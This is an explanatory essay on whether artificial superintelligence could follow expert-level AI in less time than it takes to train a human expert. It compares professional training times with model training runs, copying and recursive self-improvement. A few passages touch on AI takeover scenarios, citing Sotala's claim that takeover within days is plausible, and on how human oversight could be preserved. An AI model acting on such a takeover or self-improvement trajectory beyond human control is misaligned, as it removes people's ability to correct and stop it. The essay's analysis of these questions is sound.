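# Why artificial superintelligence could arrive faster than a human expert can be trained, and what follows from that speed

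## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No company has publicly shown such a system. Some forecasters argue that once AI matches individual experts, superintelligence could follow in less time than it takes to train a human professional.

The argument starts from the fact that software is much easier to copy than human skill. A surgeon spends well over a decade in university, medical school and supervised practice, and most of the resulting skill is lost when the surgeon retires. A hospital that needs a second surgeon has to start again with another student. A trained AI model is a file that its holder can copy in minutes, and the copy contains everything the original learned. The argument covers only the thinking part of a surgeon's job, such as diagnosis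 and planning, and not physical work such as suturing.

The argument has five premises:

1. A person needs years to become an expert, and passes that knowledge on slowly.
2. Developers can train a model to the same level in less time.
3. They can copy a trained model almost at once.
4. The copies can combine their work and their learning.
5. The copies can go to work on improving AI.

If these assumptions hold, AI could go from expert level to superintelligence in less time than it takes to train a new human expert. Expert level here means doing a qualified professional's actual work as well as that professional does, not just passing the exams.

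The conclusion requires only that the gap between expert-level AI and superintelligence is shorter than the time it takes to train a professional. If the training takes thirteen years, a gap of twelve years is enough. The conclusion sets no date for expert-level AI. Someone can accept the claim about the surgeon and still reject an "intelligence explosion", which is a much stronger idea. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

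The premises are also not equally important. Premise 2 matters less than its place in the list suggests, because developers have already trained the first expert-level model by the time the gap opens. After that, training time matters mainly as the length of each later round of improvement. Premises 3 and 4 might be enough without premise 5, if a large number of expert-level copies working together already outdoes any human organisation. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single system exceeded the human level.

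### Weights, copies and agents

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. In a training run, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The largest runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Comparing a student's decade with a model's three months leaves out the years of research into methods that come before any such run.

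When the training run ends, the weights are ordinary data on a disk. Inference means running the finished model to do work. A copy is one running instance of the model, with the same weights as all the others. An agent is a copy that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a new instruction at each step. For example, a copy acts as an agent when it reads a patient's records, looks up the relevant trials, drafts a treatment plan and revises it, but not when it answers a single question about a drug dose.

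"Copying" in premise 3 can mean duplicating the file or running the duplicate. Duplicating the file is fast and costs next to nothing. Running the duplicate takes compute, the computing capacity that developers divide among training, experiments and inference. A firm with a million duplicates and one server gets only one server's worth of work. The premise is therefore almost trivially true of files, but for working copies it depends on hardware. Chan and colleagues think a single leading developer already has enough hardware to run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

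### How high the bar for superintelligence is

How soon superintelligence could follow expert-level AI depends a good deal on what counts as superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They reserve artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. This definition excludes programs like AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go.

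They define the bar with a hypothetical contest. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably beat such groups, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 cutoff stops the humans from winning by first building an ASI and asking it to solve the problem.

Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 expert-years. Matching that within one year would take 200,000 copies of an expert-level AI running at human speed, or 20,000 running at ten times human speed. Even those numbers would be enough only if the work could be divided cleanly among the copies, which is not possible for a problem that needs one long chain of reasoning.

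Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set a looser standard, which *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) takes as a starting point. Under this standard, a superintelligence is any mind that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field they care about. The definition includes no group size or time limit, so a system could qualify and still lose DeepMind's contest. Bostrom also separates three kinds. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The first two don't require any single copy to be cleverer than a good professional, which is why copying matters so much to the argument.

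Genewein and colleagues lower the bar further by suggesting that a system that only matches experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. This seems right as far as it goes, since no living person is at once a competent cardiologist, tax lawyer and bridge engineer. But if expert level in every field is enough, there is no gap and the claim is true by definition. The claim is a forecast that could turn out wrong only if superintelligence has to meet the higher bar.

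### Where the argument comes from

Premise 5 is the oldest part of the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists several startups that openly pursue it, including Ricursive Intelligence and Mirendil.

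For a long time most researchers thought the step beyond human level would be slow. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts how likely it was that, once human-level machine intelligence existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Respondents from a list of the hundred leading AI authors gave 5% and 50%. Training a surgeon takes more than two years and less than thirty, so these answers don't settle whether superintelligence would arrive sooner. They also predate the current generation of models.

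Sotala drew on psychological research into expertise. People become experts by building mental representations through practice and feedback, and an AI system could build its own equivalents faster and from more examples at once. Sotala compares AlphaGo, which trained for perhaps a year, with its opponent Lee Sedol, who had played professionally since 1995, a roughly twenty-fold difference in learning time. Go is a favourable case because a program can simulate the game perfectly and practise against itself. Sotala grants that nobody can simulate human behaviour so well, but argues that recorded human interaction could fill much of the gap. The paper ends by calling takeover within days or weeks plausible, which goes well beyond what the Go example supports.

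In a single paragraph of *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, stated premises 1, 3 and 4. He called human education "a slow and painful process" and contrasted it with thousands of identical digital agents that study different data and pool what they learn. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) wrote that each new adult takes nine months of pregnancy and around twenty years of schooling and parenting, and inherits only half of each parent's genes and none of their training.

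Later versions of the argument mostly make premise 5 a stronger claim. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) asks the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of one artificial AI researcher working around the clock, and calculates that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is five years old. Both figures are illustrations, not measurements.

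### What digital systems have that people lack

The premises lean on general facts about software, and Genewein and colleagues list six. Each grows with more or faster compute.

- Input and output speed. A model can take in several books in seconds.
- Processing speed. More compute lets a model think faster, or follow more lines of thought at the same time.
- Memory. A model can hold far more in view at once than a person can, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
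- Independence from any one machine. A model can move to a better computer, possibly while it is running.
- Exact replication. Operators can duplicate a system together with its accumulated experience, back it up, pause it and start it again.
- Shared experience. One copy's experience can serve as training material for the others, and identical copies can even exchange the adjustments to their weights.

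Exact replication is premise 3, and shared experience is most of premise 4. The first three items affect how much each copy gets done in a day, and therefore how many copies it takes to replace a given number of experts. Human teams are more limited, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes to low communication rates, since people can pass on what they know only as fast as they can speak or write.

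Genewein and colleagues also mention drawbacks of digital hardware. Analogue hardware, which is more like the brain than a digital chip is, could in principle do the same work with less energy.

### Who disputes which premise

On premise 1, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence accepts that human communication is slow but argues that this slowness is useful, because it forces people to form deep models and abstractions that machines may never need and so may never acquire. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whom Sotala answers at length, disputes premise 2, arguing that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Nobody seriously disputes that files copy exactly, but Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies takes more compute and energy. They also raise the main doubt about premise 4, which is that larger groups need more coordination and may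 soon hit diminishing returns.

Premise 5 is the most disputed. The fastest scenarios assume that growth can keep accelerating for long, which the philosopher David Thorstad rejects. The specialists interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether and when recursive improvement will happen.

Others accept much of the technical argument but doubt the outcome. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to behave like a "normal technology", which societies absorb at a manageable pace. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sympathetic to such sceptics but holds that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Training a surgeon takes a decade or more, so a loop that runs several times slower than enthusiasts expect might still finish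 within that time.

### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone judging the claim needs answers to the following, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. How long does it take to train a human expert, and when does the clock start?
2. How long does it take to train a model to the same level, with and without the research that comes first?
3. How many copies can the available compute run at once?
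4. What can those copies do together that one expert cannot?
5. Does the model do the expert's work, or does it only pass the exams?
6. How much faster does AI improve once AI does the research?
7. Which bottlenecks, meaning inputs that nobody can speed up, limit the whole process near expert level?
8. How much of the resulting work can people check? The easy part is checkable tasks, where a fast automatic test settles whether the result is right, as with a formal proof or code that comes with tests.
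9. Where checking falls behind, what preserves human oversight, that is, people's ability to understand, correct and stop what AI systems do?

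## How long it takes to train a human expert

Training time depends on the kind of expert and on when the count starts. The most useful starting point is leaving school, because from then on a future surgeon's education differs from everybody else's. Counting from birth would add about eighteen years to every figure, and counting from the end of a first degree would remove three or four. The count ends when the person is allowed to practise without supervision.

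In the United States, becoming a lawyer takes seven years of study, four as an undergraduate and three in law school, followed by a bar exam, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers*. Engineers need about eight years. A first degree usually takes four, and the National Society of Professional Engineers lists another four years of qualifying experience, typically under a licensed engineer, as a licensing requirement in every state.

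Doctors take longest to train. *The Road to Becoming a Doctor*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), gives a range of seven to 15 years, not counting college. An older AAMC leaflet includes college and gives 11 to 16. Family doctors are at the low end, taking 11 years from high school to independent practice according to *Becoming a Doctor*, from the American College of Osteopathic Family Physicians. General surgeons take 13 because their residency, the supervised hospital training after medical school, lasts five years. Some specialists then add a fellowship of one to three years.

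England organises the same professions differently. Most future doctors go straight from school into a medical degree of five or six years. The British Medical Association's *Medical training pathway* (2024) then lists two years of general hospital training, followed by about three years for general practice or five to seven for other specialties. Solicitors need a degree or its equivalent, two exams and two years of legal work, according to the regulator's page *Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE) route*. The Engineering Council's *Chartered Engineer (CEng)* sets no number of years for chartered engineers, but asks for learning to master's level and proof of competence. Building that competence typically takes four to six years of work, according to *Registration grades* by the engineering surveyors' institution CICES.

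| Years from leaving school to independent practice | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer (solicitor in England) | 7 | about 5 |
| Engineer (licensed or chartered) | about 8 | 8 to 10 |
| Family doctor | 11 | 10 to 11 |
| Other specialist doctor | 13 for a general surgeon, up to 19 | 12 to 15 |

These figures are close to minimums, and real careers run slower. In *Squared* (2026), the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) describes 67 engineers and surveyors who volunteered to help write its exams. On average they were 41 and had been licensed for 9.2 years, so they got their licences at about 32, some fourteen years after leaving school, compared with the official eight. The volunteers are a small and unusual group, but the gap is large.

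### What the years contain

The totals combine study, supervised practice, licensing and the slower process of earning trust, in very different proportions. A US surgeon studies for eight years and then works under supervision for five. A US engineer splits the time evenly between study and supervised work. A US lawyer can in principle qualify with no supervised practice, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists no on-the-job training as required for entry. An English solicitor qualifies about two years sooner than a US lawyer and has already done two years of legal work. The US route is longer but requires less practice, so the total is a poor guide to how much a person has learned.

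Licensing exams take a few days, but the rules around licensing can add waiting time. Many English doctors finish two or three years of core training and then must compete for a higher training post, which the BMA warns they may not get.

A change to engineering licensing in Nevada came close to an experiment on whether the required years of work teach what the exam tests. US candidates traditionally had to work for four years before they could take the final licensing exam, the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE). In 2005 Nevada began letting them take it at any point after an earlier exam on fundamentals, though the licence still required four years' experience. *A Matter of Timing* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2013) reports the results after 16 rounds of the exam. Among candidates with less than four years' experience, 51% passed, compared with 50% of those with four or more. The early group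 did better in civil engineering (50% against 45%) and worse in the other branches (52% against 58%), but neither difference was statistically significant.

NCEES's national pass rates seem to conflict with the Nevada result, because they peak at four years of experience and are lower for candidates with less or more. More experience is unlikely to make an engineer worse, so the decline after year four suggests that the exam partly measures how recently candidates did their coursework, or that stronger candidates don't put it off. In Nevada, most early candidates still waited at least two years, until they felt ready, so the equal pass rates there don't show that engineers learn nothing in the four years.

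Washington State has also separated the exam from the experience, but its licensing board stresses in *Exam Changes Coming* that candidates must still complete the experience before they can get a licence. Regulators evidently want something from those years that the exam doesn't test, such as judgement on real projects and a record that other engineers will vouch for. By contrast, many US medical schools now let trainees progress once they have shown that they can do a task safely, rather than after a set number of hours, according to the AAMC.

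Professionals continue to earn trust after they are licensed. Most US states check a prospective lawyer's character before admission, and law firms then usually start new lawyers as associates on teams with more experienced colleagues. The totals in the table don't include this period after licensing.

### How much practice expertise takes

The idea that expertise takes ten years comes from research on chess. In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody on record had become a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense involvement in the game. Twenty years later K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues asked violinists to estimate how much they had practised each year of their lives. By age 20 the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished group about 4,600. The writer Malcolm Gladwell turned the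 first figure into the "10,000-hour rule".

A full-time job of 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year comes to 2,000 hours, so 10,000 hours takes five years. But few people can concentrate fully for eight hours a day. Someone who manages four good hours a day, 250 days a year, needs ten years, which happens to match the chess figure.

The hours of practice needed to become an expert vary by field and by person. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reject the popular 10,000-hour rule and estimate that winning an international piano competition takes around 25,000 hours. In chess, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) found that some players reached master level after little more than 3,000 hours, while others needed over 23,000. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about eighteen months for the fastest players and more than eleven years for the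 slowest.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara and colleagues, 2014) pooled 88 studies covering 11,135 people and compared each person's accumulated practice with their performance. Practice accounted for 12% of the variance in performance, a measure of how much people differ. At 100%, hours of practice alone would be enough to predict everyone's performance. The share was highest in games (26%), followed by music (21%), sports (18%), education (4%) and the professions (under 1%).

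The figure for professions matters most here, but it has the weakest evidence. It rests on seven results from 321 people, and the correlation is too small to distinguish from zero. A low figure also doesn't mean that a hospital could skip the residency. If every surgeon in a sample has done the same five years, hours of training can't explain why some are better than others, even though all of them learned from it.

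Ericsson and Harwell object that Macnamara and colleagues counted the wrong thing. Ericsson had defined deliberate practice narrowly, as individual training that a qualified teacher designs, with a clear goal, immediate feedback and repeated attempts. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the results that met stricter criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. They have a stake in the answer, and the correction more than doubles the figure. But they also distinguish deliberate practice from "naïve practice", which is simply doing a job as the demands come in. Much of an engineer's four years, or about 8,000 working hours, probably consists of naïve practice, so the hours of deliberate practice are far fewer.

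Both sides would accept that skilled performance takes long training. They disagree about why some people become better than others, and neither side's figures show how many hours of training it takes to become a competent lawyer or engineer.

### The burden of knowledge

The training period may also be getting longer. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones notes that an education, unlike a machine, can't be handed from one person to another. People are born knowing very little and absorb information at a limited rate, so as the stock of knowledge grows, each generation has more to learn before it can add to it. People can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a narrower field and relying on colleagues who know the rest.

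Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, using birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. The age at which people first appeared as inventors rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. The age data are the least reliable, because Jones could match birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those were not a random sample.

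Age at first invention was much the same in every field, however much there was to learn. Jones's explanation is that people choosing a career won't accept a longer education in one field if another pays as well after a shorter one, so in fields with more to learn they specialise more and work in bigger teams.

The age at which inventors start rose by 0.66 years per decade, which is small next to the 13 years it takes to train a surgeon. If the trend had continued after 1999, inventors would now be starting less than two years later than they did then. The narrowing of expertise probably matters more for the comparison with AI, because each new expert covers a smaller part of the field and the same job takes more of them.

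### Why a thousand specialists take as long as ten

Suppose a government decides in December 2026 to train ten more surgeons from scratch on the US pattern. Students who finish high school in 2027 will complete their training in 2040. Training a thousand would take just as long, provided there were enough places, because each student has to take the anatomy course and spend five years in residency, even if others have already learned the material.

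Total training grows with the number of surgeons, from 130 person-years for ten to 13,000 for a thousand, and so does the cost. The AAMC puts the direct cost of US residency training at $26.49 billion a year and counts about 167,000 residents, or very roughly $160,000 per resident per year. At that rate, five years of residency would cost about $8 million for ten surgeons and $800 million for a thousand.

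In practice, training the thousand would probably take longer, because residency places are scarce. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, helps to pay for them, but its payments have been effectively frozen since 1997 and cover only 24% of the direct cost. The AAMC cites projections of a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. A student who left an American high school in 2026 and took the standard route would not finish training until 2037, even as a family doctor, too late to reduce that shortage.

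A government can get surgeons sooner by steering new medical graduates into surgical training, which takes five years, or by recruiting surgeons from abroad. These options take doctors from other specialties or other countries, so they don't add to the world's supply of doctors.

### Which number to compare with AI

People most often get the baseline wrong by counting licensing years as learning. The full 13 years, including waiting time, is the right figure for judging whether superintelligence would arrive before a new surgeon does, because the country waits that long for the surgeon. It is too long for comparing how fast machines and people learn, and the Nevada results suggest that the engineer's eight years may be too long for that comparison as well.

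In the AI argument, expert level means the standard of an ordinary qualified professional, which is much lower than that of the best in the world, though people often confuse the two. Simon and Chase were writing about chess grandmasters, and Ericsson's figure of 10,000 hours was for the best students at an elite music academy. Even the least accomplished violinists in Ericsson's study, with 4,600 hours, were advanced students.

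The choice of profession can also determine whether superintelligence would arrive before a new expert could be trained. If the gap between expert-level AI and superintelligence were six years, it would be shorter than an American lawyer's training but longer than an English solicitor's. A ten-year gap would still be shorter than a surgeon's training, but not an American engineer's on the official timetable. For the claim to hold for every profession in the table, the gap would have to be shorter than five years.

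## How long it takes to train a model to the same level

Figures for how long it takes to train an AI model range from minutes to decades. Most are correct, because the answer depends on when the count starts, as it does with engineers. There are four possible starting points, and people often switch between them in the middle of an argument.

- Field time starts when researchers first try to get a machine to do the task.
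- Development time is the human work behind one particular model: choosing methods, collecting data and running experiments, including those that fail.
- Run time is the length of the final training run.
- Adaptation time is how long it takes to teach a new skill to a model that already exists.

A surgeon's thirteen years of training are most comparable to a model's run time, because the student starts with a curriculum that other people spent centuries working out. Machines look far slower than the student when measured by field time and far faster when measured by adaptation time. The fair comparison for adaptation time is how long a qualified doctor takes to change specialty.

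### Chess, shogi and Go

The most quoted short training time is that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) described in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. It started with the rules and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. The training program used each finished game to adjust the network to better predict who would win from a given position and which moves a longer search would favour. The improved network then played the next games.

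AlphaZero trained for about 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days on Go. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

The team used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the practice games and another 16 to update the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to play the chess games and 178 years to play the Go games. Extra teachers can't speed up a degree the way extra chips speed up a training run.

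The nine hours also exclude the human work. AlphaZero was a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program whose settings DeepMind had already tuned. The field as a whole took longer to reach the top human level in chess, with 47 years between Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess and the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion. Once the method existed, though, Silver and colleagues could use it for all three games with nearly all the settings unchanged.

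### Inside the training run of a language model

Language models learn first from text instead of self-play, because nobody can simulate a courtroom as exactly as a chessboard. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gets better at predicting the next one. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

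Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In one part, the model learns to imitate good answers. In another, called reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on tasks with checkable results, such as maths problems with known answers.

Most companies don't publish a training timetable, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one. The version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including crashes and restarts, a day and a half on specialised data such as code and maths, and one day on long documents. Post-training took the other nine, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different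 settings. At $2 per chip per hour, the total cost was $2.75 million.

Training Olmo 3 took 56 days, about one eighty-fifth of the time it takes to train a surgeon. But Olmo 3 was never among the strongest models, and the team says the 56 days cover applying a recipe it had already settled on and exclude the research that produced the recipe.

For the frontier, the best available figure is an estimate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. The article gives no source for the duration. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion adds no independent support, since it comes from multiplying the same chips and days by $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. The duration is plausible all the same. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days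 on about 25,000 older chips, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

If both figures are right, run time hardly changed in three and a half years while the number of chips quadrupled. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI found that the run times of 38 frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, a run as long as GPT-4's would have grown to about ten months by the time of Astra.

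Epoch AI also calculates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better methods and chips. In a simplified version of the reasoning, a developer wants the strongest possible model in D years, and progress multiplies the useful work per dollar by e^g each year. Starting after s years leaves D − s years for the run, so the total useful work is proportional to e^(gs) × (D − s). That product is largest when the run lasts 1/g years.

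Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Together they improve 4.05-fold a year, so g, the natural logarithm of 4.05, is about 1.4, and the best training run lasts 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months.

Under this formula, the best run length would shrink to about four and a half months if AI researchers made algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. Because faster progress makes long runs less worthwhile, run time is unlikely to stretch the gap between expert level and superintelligence to a decade.

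### The work behind the run

The final training run uses a small part of the computing that goes into a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final runs of the models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training data that models write) and models the companies never released. These figures measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual computation.

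Olmo 3's final training run used about 1.4 million chip-hours. Generating synthetic training data for the Olmo 3 family took roughly another 4.9 million, on a different type of chip, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

Development time in years is harder to determine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the model to years of research. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that Huang counted four years from ChatGPT to Astra. That is less than any of the professional training times in the previous section, but it leaves out the research that made ChatGPT possible.

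People also keep working during the training run. While Meta's Llama 3 models were in pretraining, the team raised the share of maths and non-English text, added newer web pages and cut back on sources that had turned out to be poor, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Most of these costs go into the first model to reach a given level, and later ones can reach it for much less. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year or more. At that rate, a run that takes 100 days today would take 33 days next year and 11 the year after, on the same chips. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a more extreme example, in which the AI start-up matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. The comparison measured how well each model predicts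 text it hasn't seen, not how well it does a professional's work.

### Adapting a model that already exists

Developers also save time by building several products on one base model. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* quizzed models on daily news to see where their knowledge stopped. The results suggested that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards all came from one pretraining run, with data ending in late December 2025. The study presents this as an inference, but it fits how developers describe their work, with a run of several months for the base model and then shorter rounds of post-training for each release.

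*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how quickly a finished model can be adapted. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct further on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. It got 17 when the team also made it think for longer before answering.

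The 26 minutes of training depended on a lot of earlier work. Olmo 3's largest model, which is the same size as Qwen's, needed about a million chip-hours of pretraining, around 140,000 times as many as this adaptation. The worked reasoning came from one of Google's Gemini models, which already had the skill. The team had filtered its 1,000 examples from 59,029 questions, and simpler ways of choosing them, such as picking at random, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average.

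Only 53.6% of the worked answers were correct, which suggests the examples mainly taught the model to reason at length, using mathematics from its pretraining. More data still helped, as a model trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 56.7% for s1.

Harder adaptations take longer. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) adapted existing models to reason in Cantonese, for which there is much less training data than for English. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 including failed runs, compared with 327 for the other training stages combined. The larger of the two models needed about three days of reinforcement learning, nearly all of it spent generating attempts at problems and learning from them. In an earlier stage with 150 rounds of training, marking the attempts took about eleven seconds in total.

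### Driving

Driving shows the largest gap between the time a person and a machine need to learn the same task. Many US states ask teenagers for about 50 hours of supervised practice before they can drive alone. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and the company that grew out of it, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. That took eleven years, and university teams had been working on the problem since the 1980s.

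The teenager spends those 50 hours adapting skills built over sixteen years of seeing, moving around and guessing what other people are about to do. A self-driving program has to acquire those skills too. The teenager already has working eyes and hands, while the companies had to develop sensors as well as software.

Regulators and the public also expect far more evidence of safety from a self-driving car than from a teenager taking a driving test. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need them to drive about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour nonstop would take more than eleven years to drive that far. Part of the decade was therefore spent proving that the cars could drive safely rather than teaching them to drive.

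Once the software works, the next car has the skill as soon as the company installs it, while 500 new teenage drivers would need a total of 25,000 hours of practice. The skill has limits, since Waymo has generally mapped and tested each new city before opening there, but cars added within a city need no separate training.

### How much a model reads

Models compensate for slow learning by training on far more text than a person could read. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, of which about half were general knowledge, a quarter maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 3 trained on roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 44 million words a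 year, and would need about 260,000 years to read that much text.

Newer models train on similar amounts of text. *Motif 3* (2026), a model with a focus on Korean, was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokens hold more text, so the same material would exceed 15 trillion tokens as other models count them. The figures for SmolLM3, a small open model, come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

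| Reading matter | Tokens | Years to read, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretraining | 15 trillion | about 260,000 |
| Motif 3, pretraining | over 15 trillion by other models' counts | over 260,000 |
| SmolLM3, before post-training | 11.2 trillion | about 190,000 |
| SmolLM3, post-training | 37.5 billion | about 640 |
| A person who only reads, for a surgeon's 13 years | 0.76 billion | 13 |

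Even post-training a small model uses far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A future surgeon who did nothing but read for thirteen years would see only about a twenty-thousandth of the text Llama 3 was trained on, and real students read much less.

AlphaZero also used a lot of training data, about 2.9 billion positions for chess. The fastest human players needed 3,000 hours to reach master level, and a person who studied one position every ten seconds would see about 1.1 million in that time. AlphaZero saw about 2,700 times as many, though it also became far stronger than a master.

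Comparing only text makes models look somewhat worse at learning than they are, because people also learn from sight, sound and touch. Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, argue that a small child has received more data through the eyes than the largest text collections contain. People also inherit a brain that evolution has shaped for learning about the physical world. But these advantages don't help much with law or tax, which a student learns mostly from words, and from far fewer of them than a model needs.

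Recent evidence suggests that the inefficiency lies mostly in pretraining. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar interactive puzzles that they have to work out by trial and error. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9%, up from 7.8% for the company's previous model. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. So a model that has already read several hundred thousand years' worth of text may learn a small new environment with as little practice as a person needs. The teenage driver's 50 hours of practice also build on long preparation.

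### Fields with little data

A specialist field may have very little text. Suppose an engineering firm has 2,000 internal reports on one type of dam, each 10,000 words long. A new engineer could read all 20 million words in under six months and learn a lot. But they amount to less than two millionths of Llama 3's training text, and a model trained on those reports alone would barely learn to form sentences. An existing model might do well with them, because it has already learned the engineering and needs only the details of this type of dam. How quickly a model learns a narrow specialty therefore depends on how closely the specialty resembles what the model has already trained on.

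David Hugh-Jones's *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025) states the pessimistic view well. Hugh-Jones argues that much professional skill is tacit: people learn it by practice and never write it down. Reinforcement learning could teach it, but only with tasks specific to each job, and nobody knows how far the tacit skills of a good lawyer would help a model become a good doctor. On this view, AI would master "domains of expertise" one at a time in "a slow grind". Parts of the essay are out of date, including its estimate that reinforcement learning makes up 1% or less of training. Whether skills transfer between professions is still an open question, and it matters a lot if superintelligence is defined to cover virtually all cognitive tasks.

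Developers have several ways around a shortage of data. AlphaZero generated its own, but it was learning games, which have complete rules and a definite winner. Genewein and colleagues expect that training on data from a model's own attempts, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. In *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI likewise expects synthetic data to fill in as good human-written text becomes scarce, and specialist data for valuable problems to become worth more. Both approaches need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and real-world feedback will be limited in some fields.

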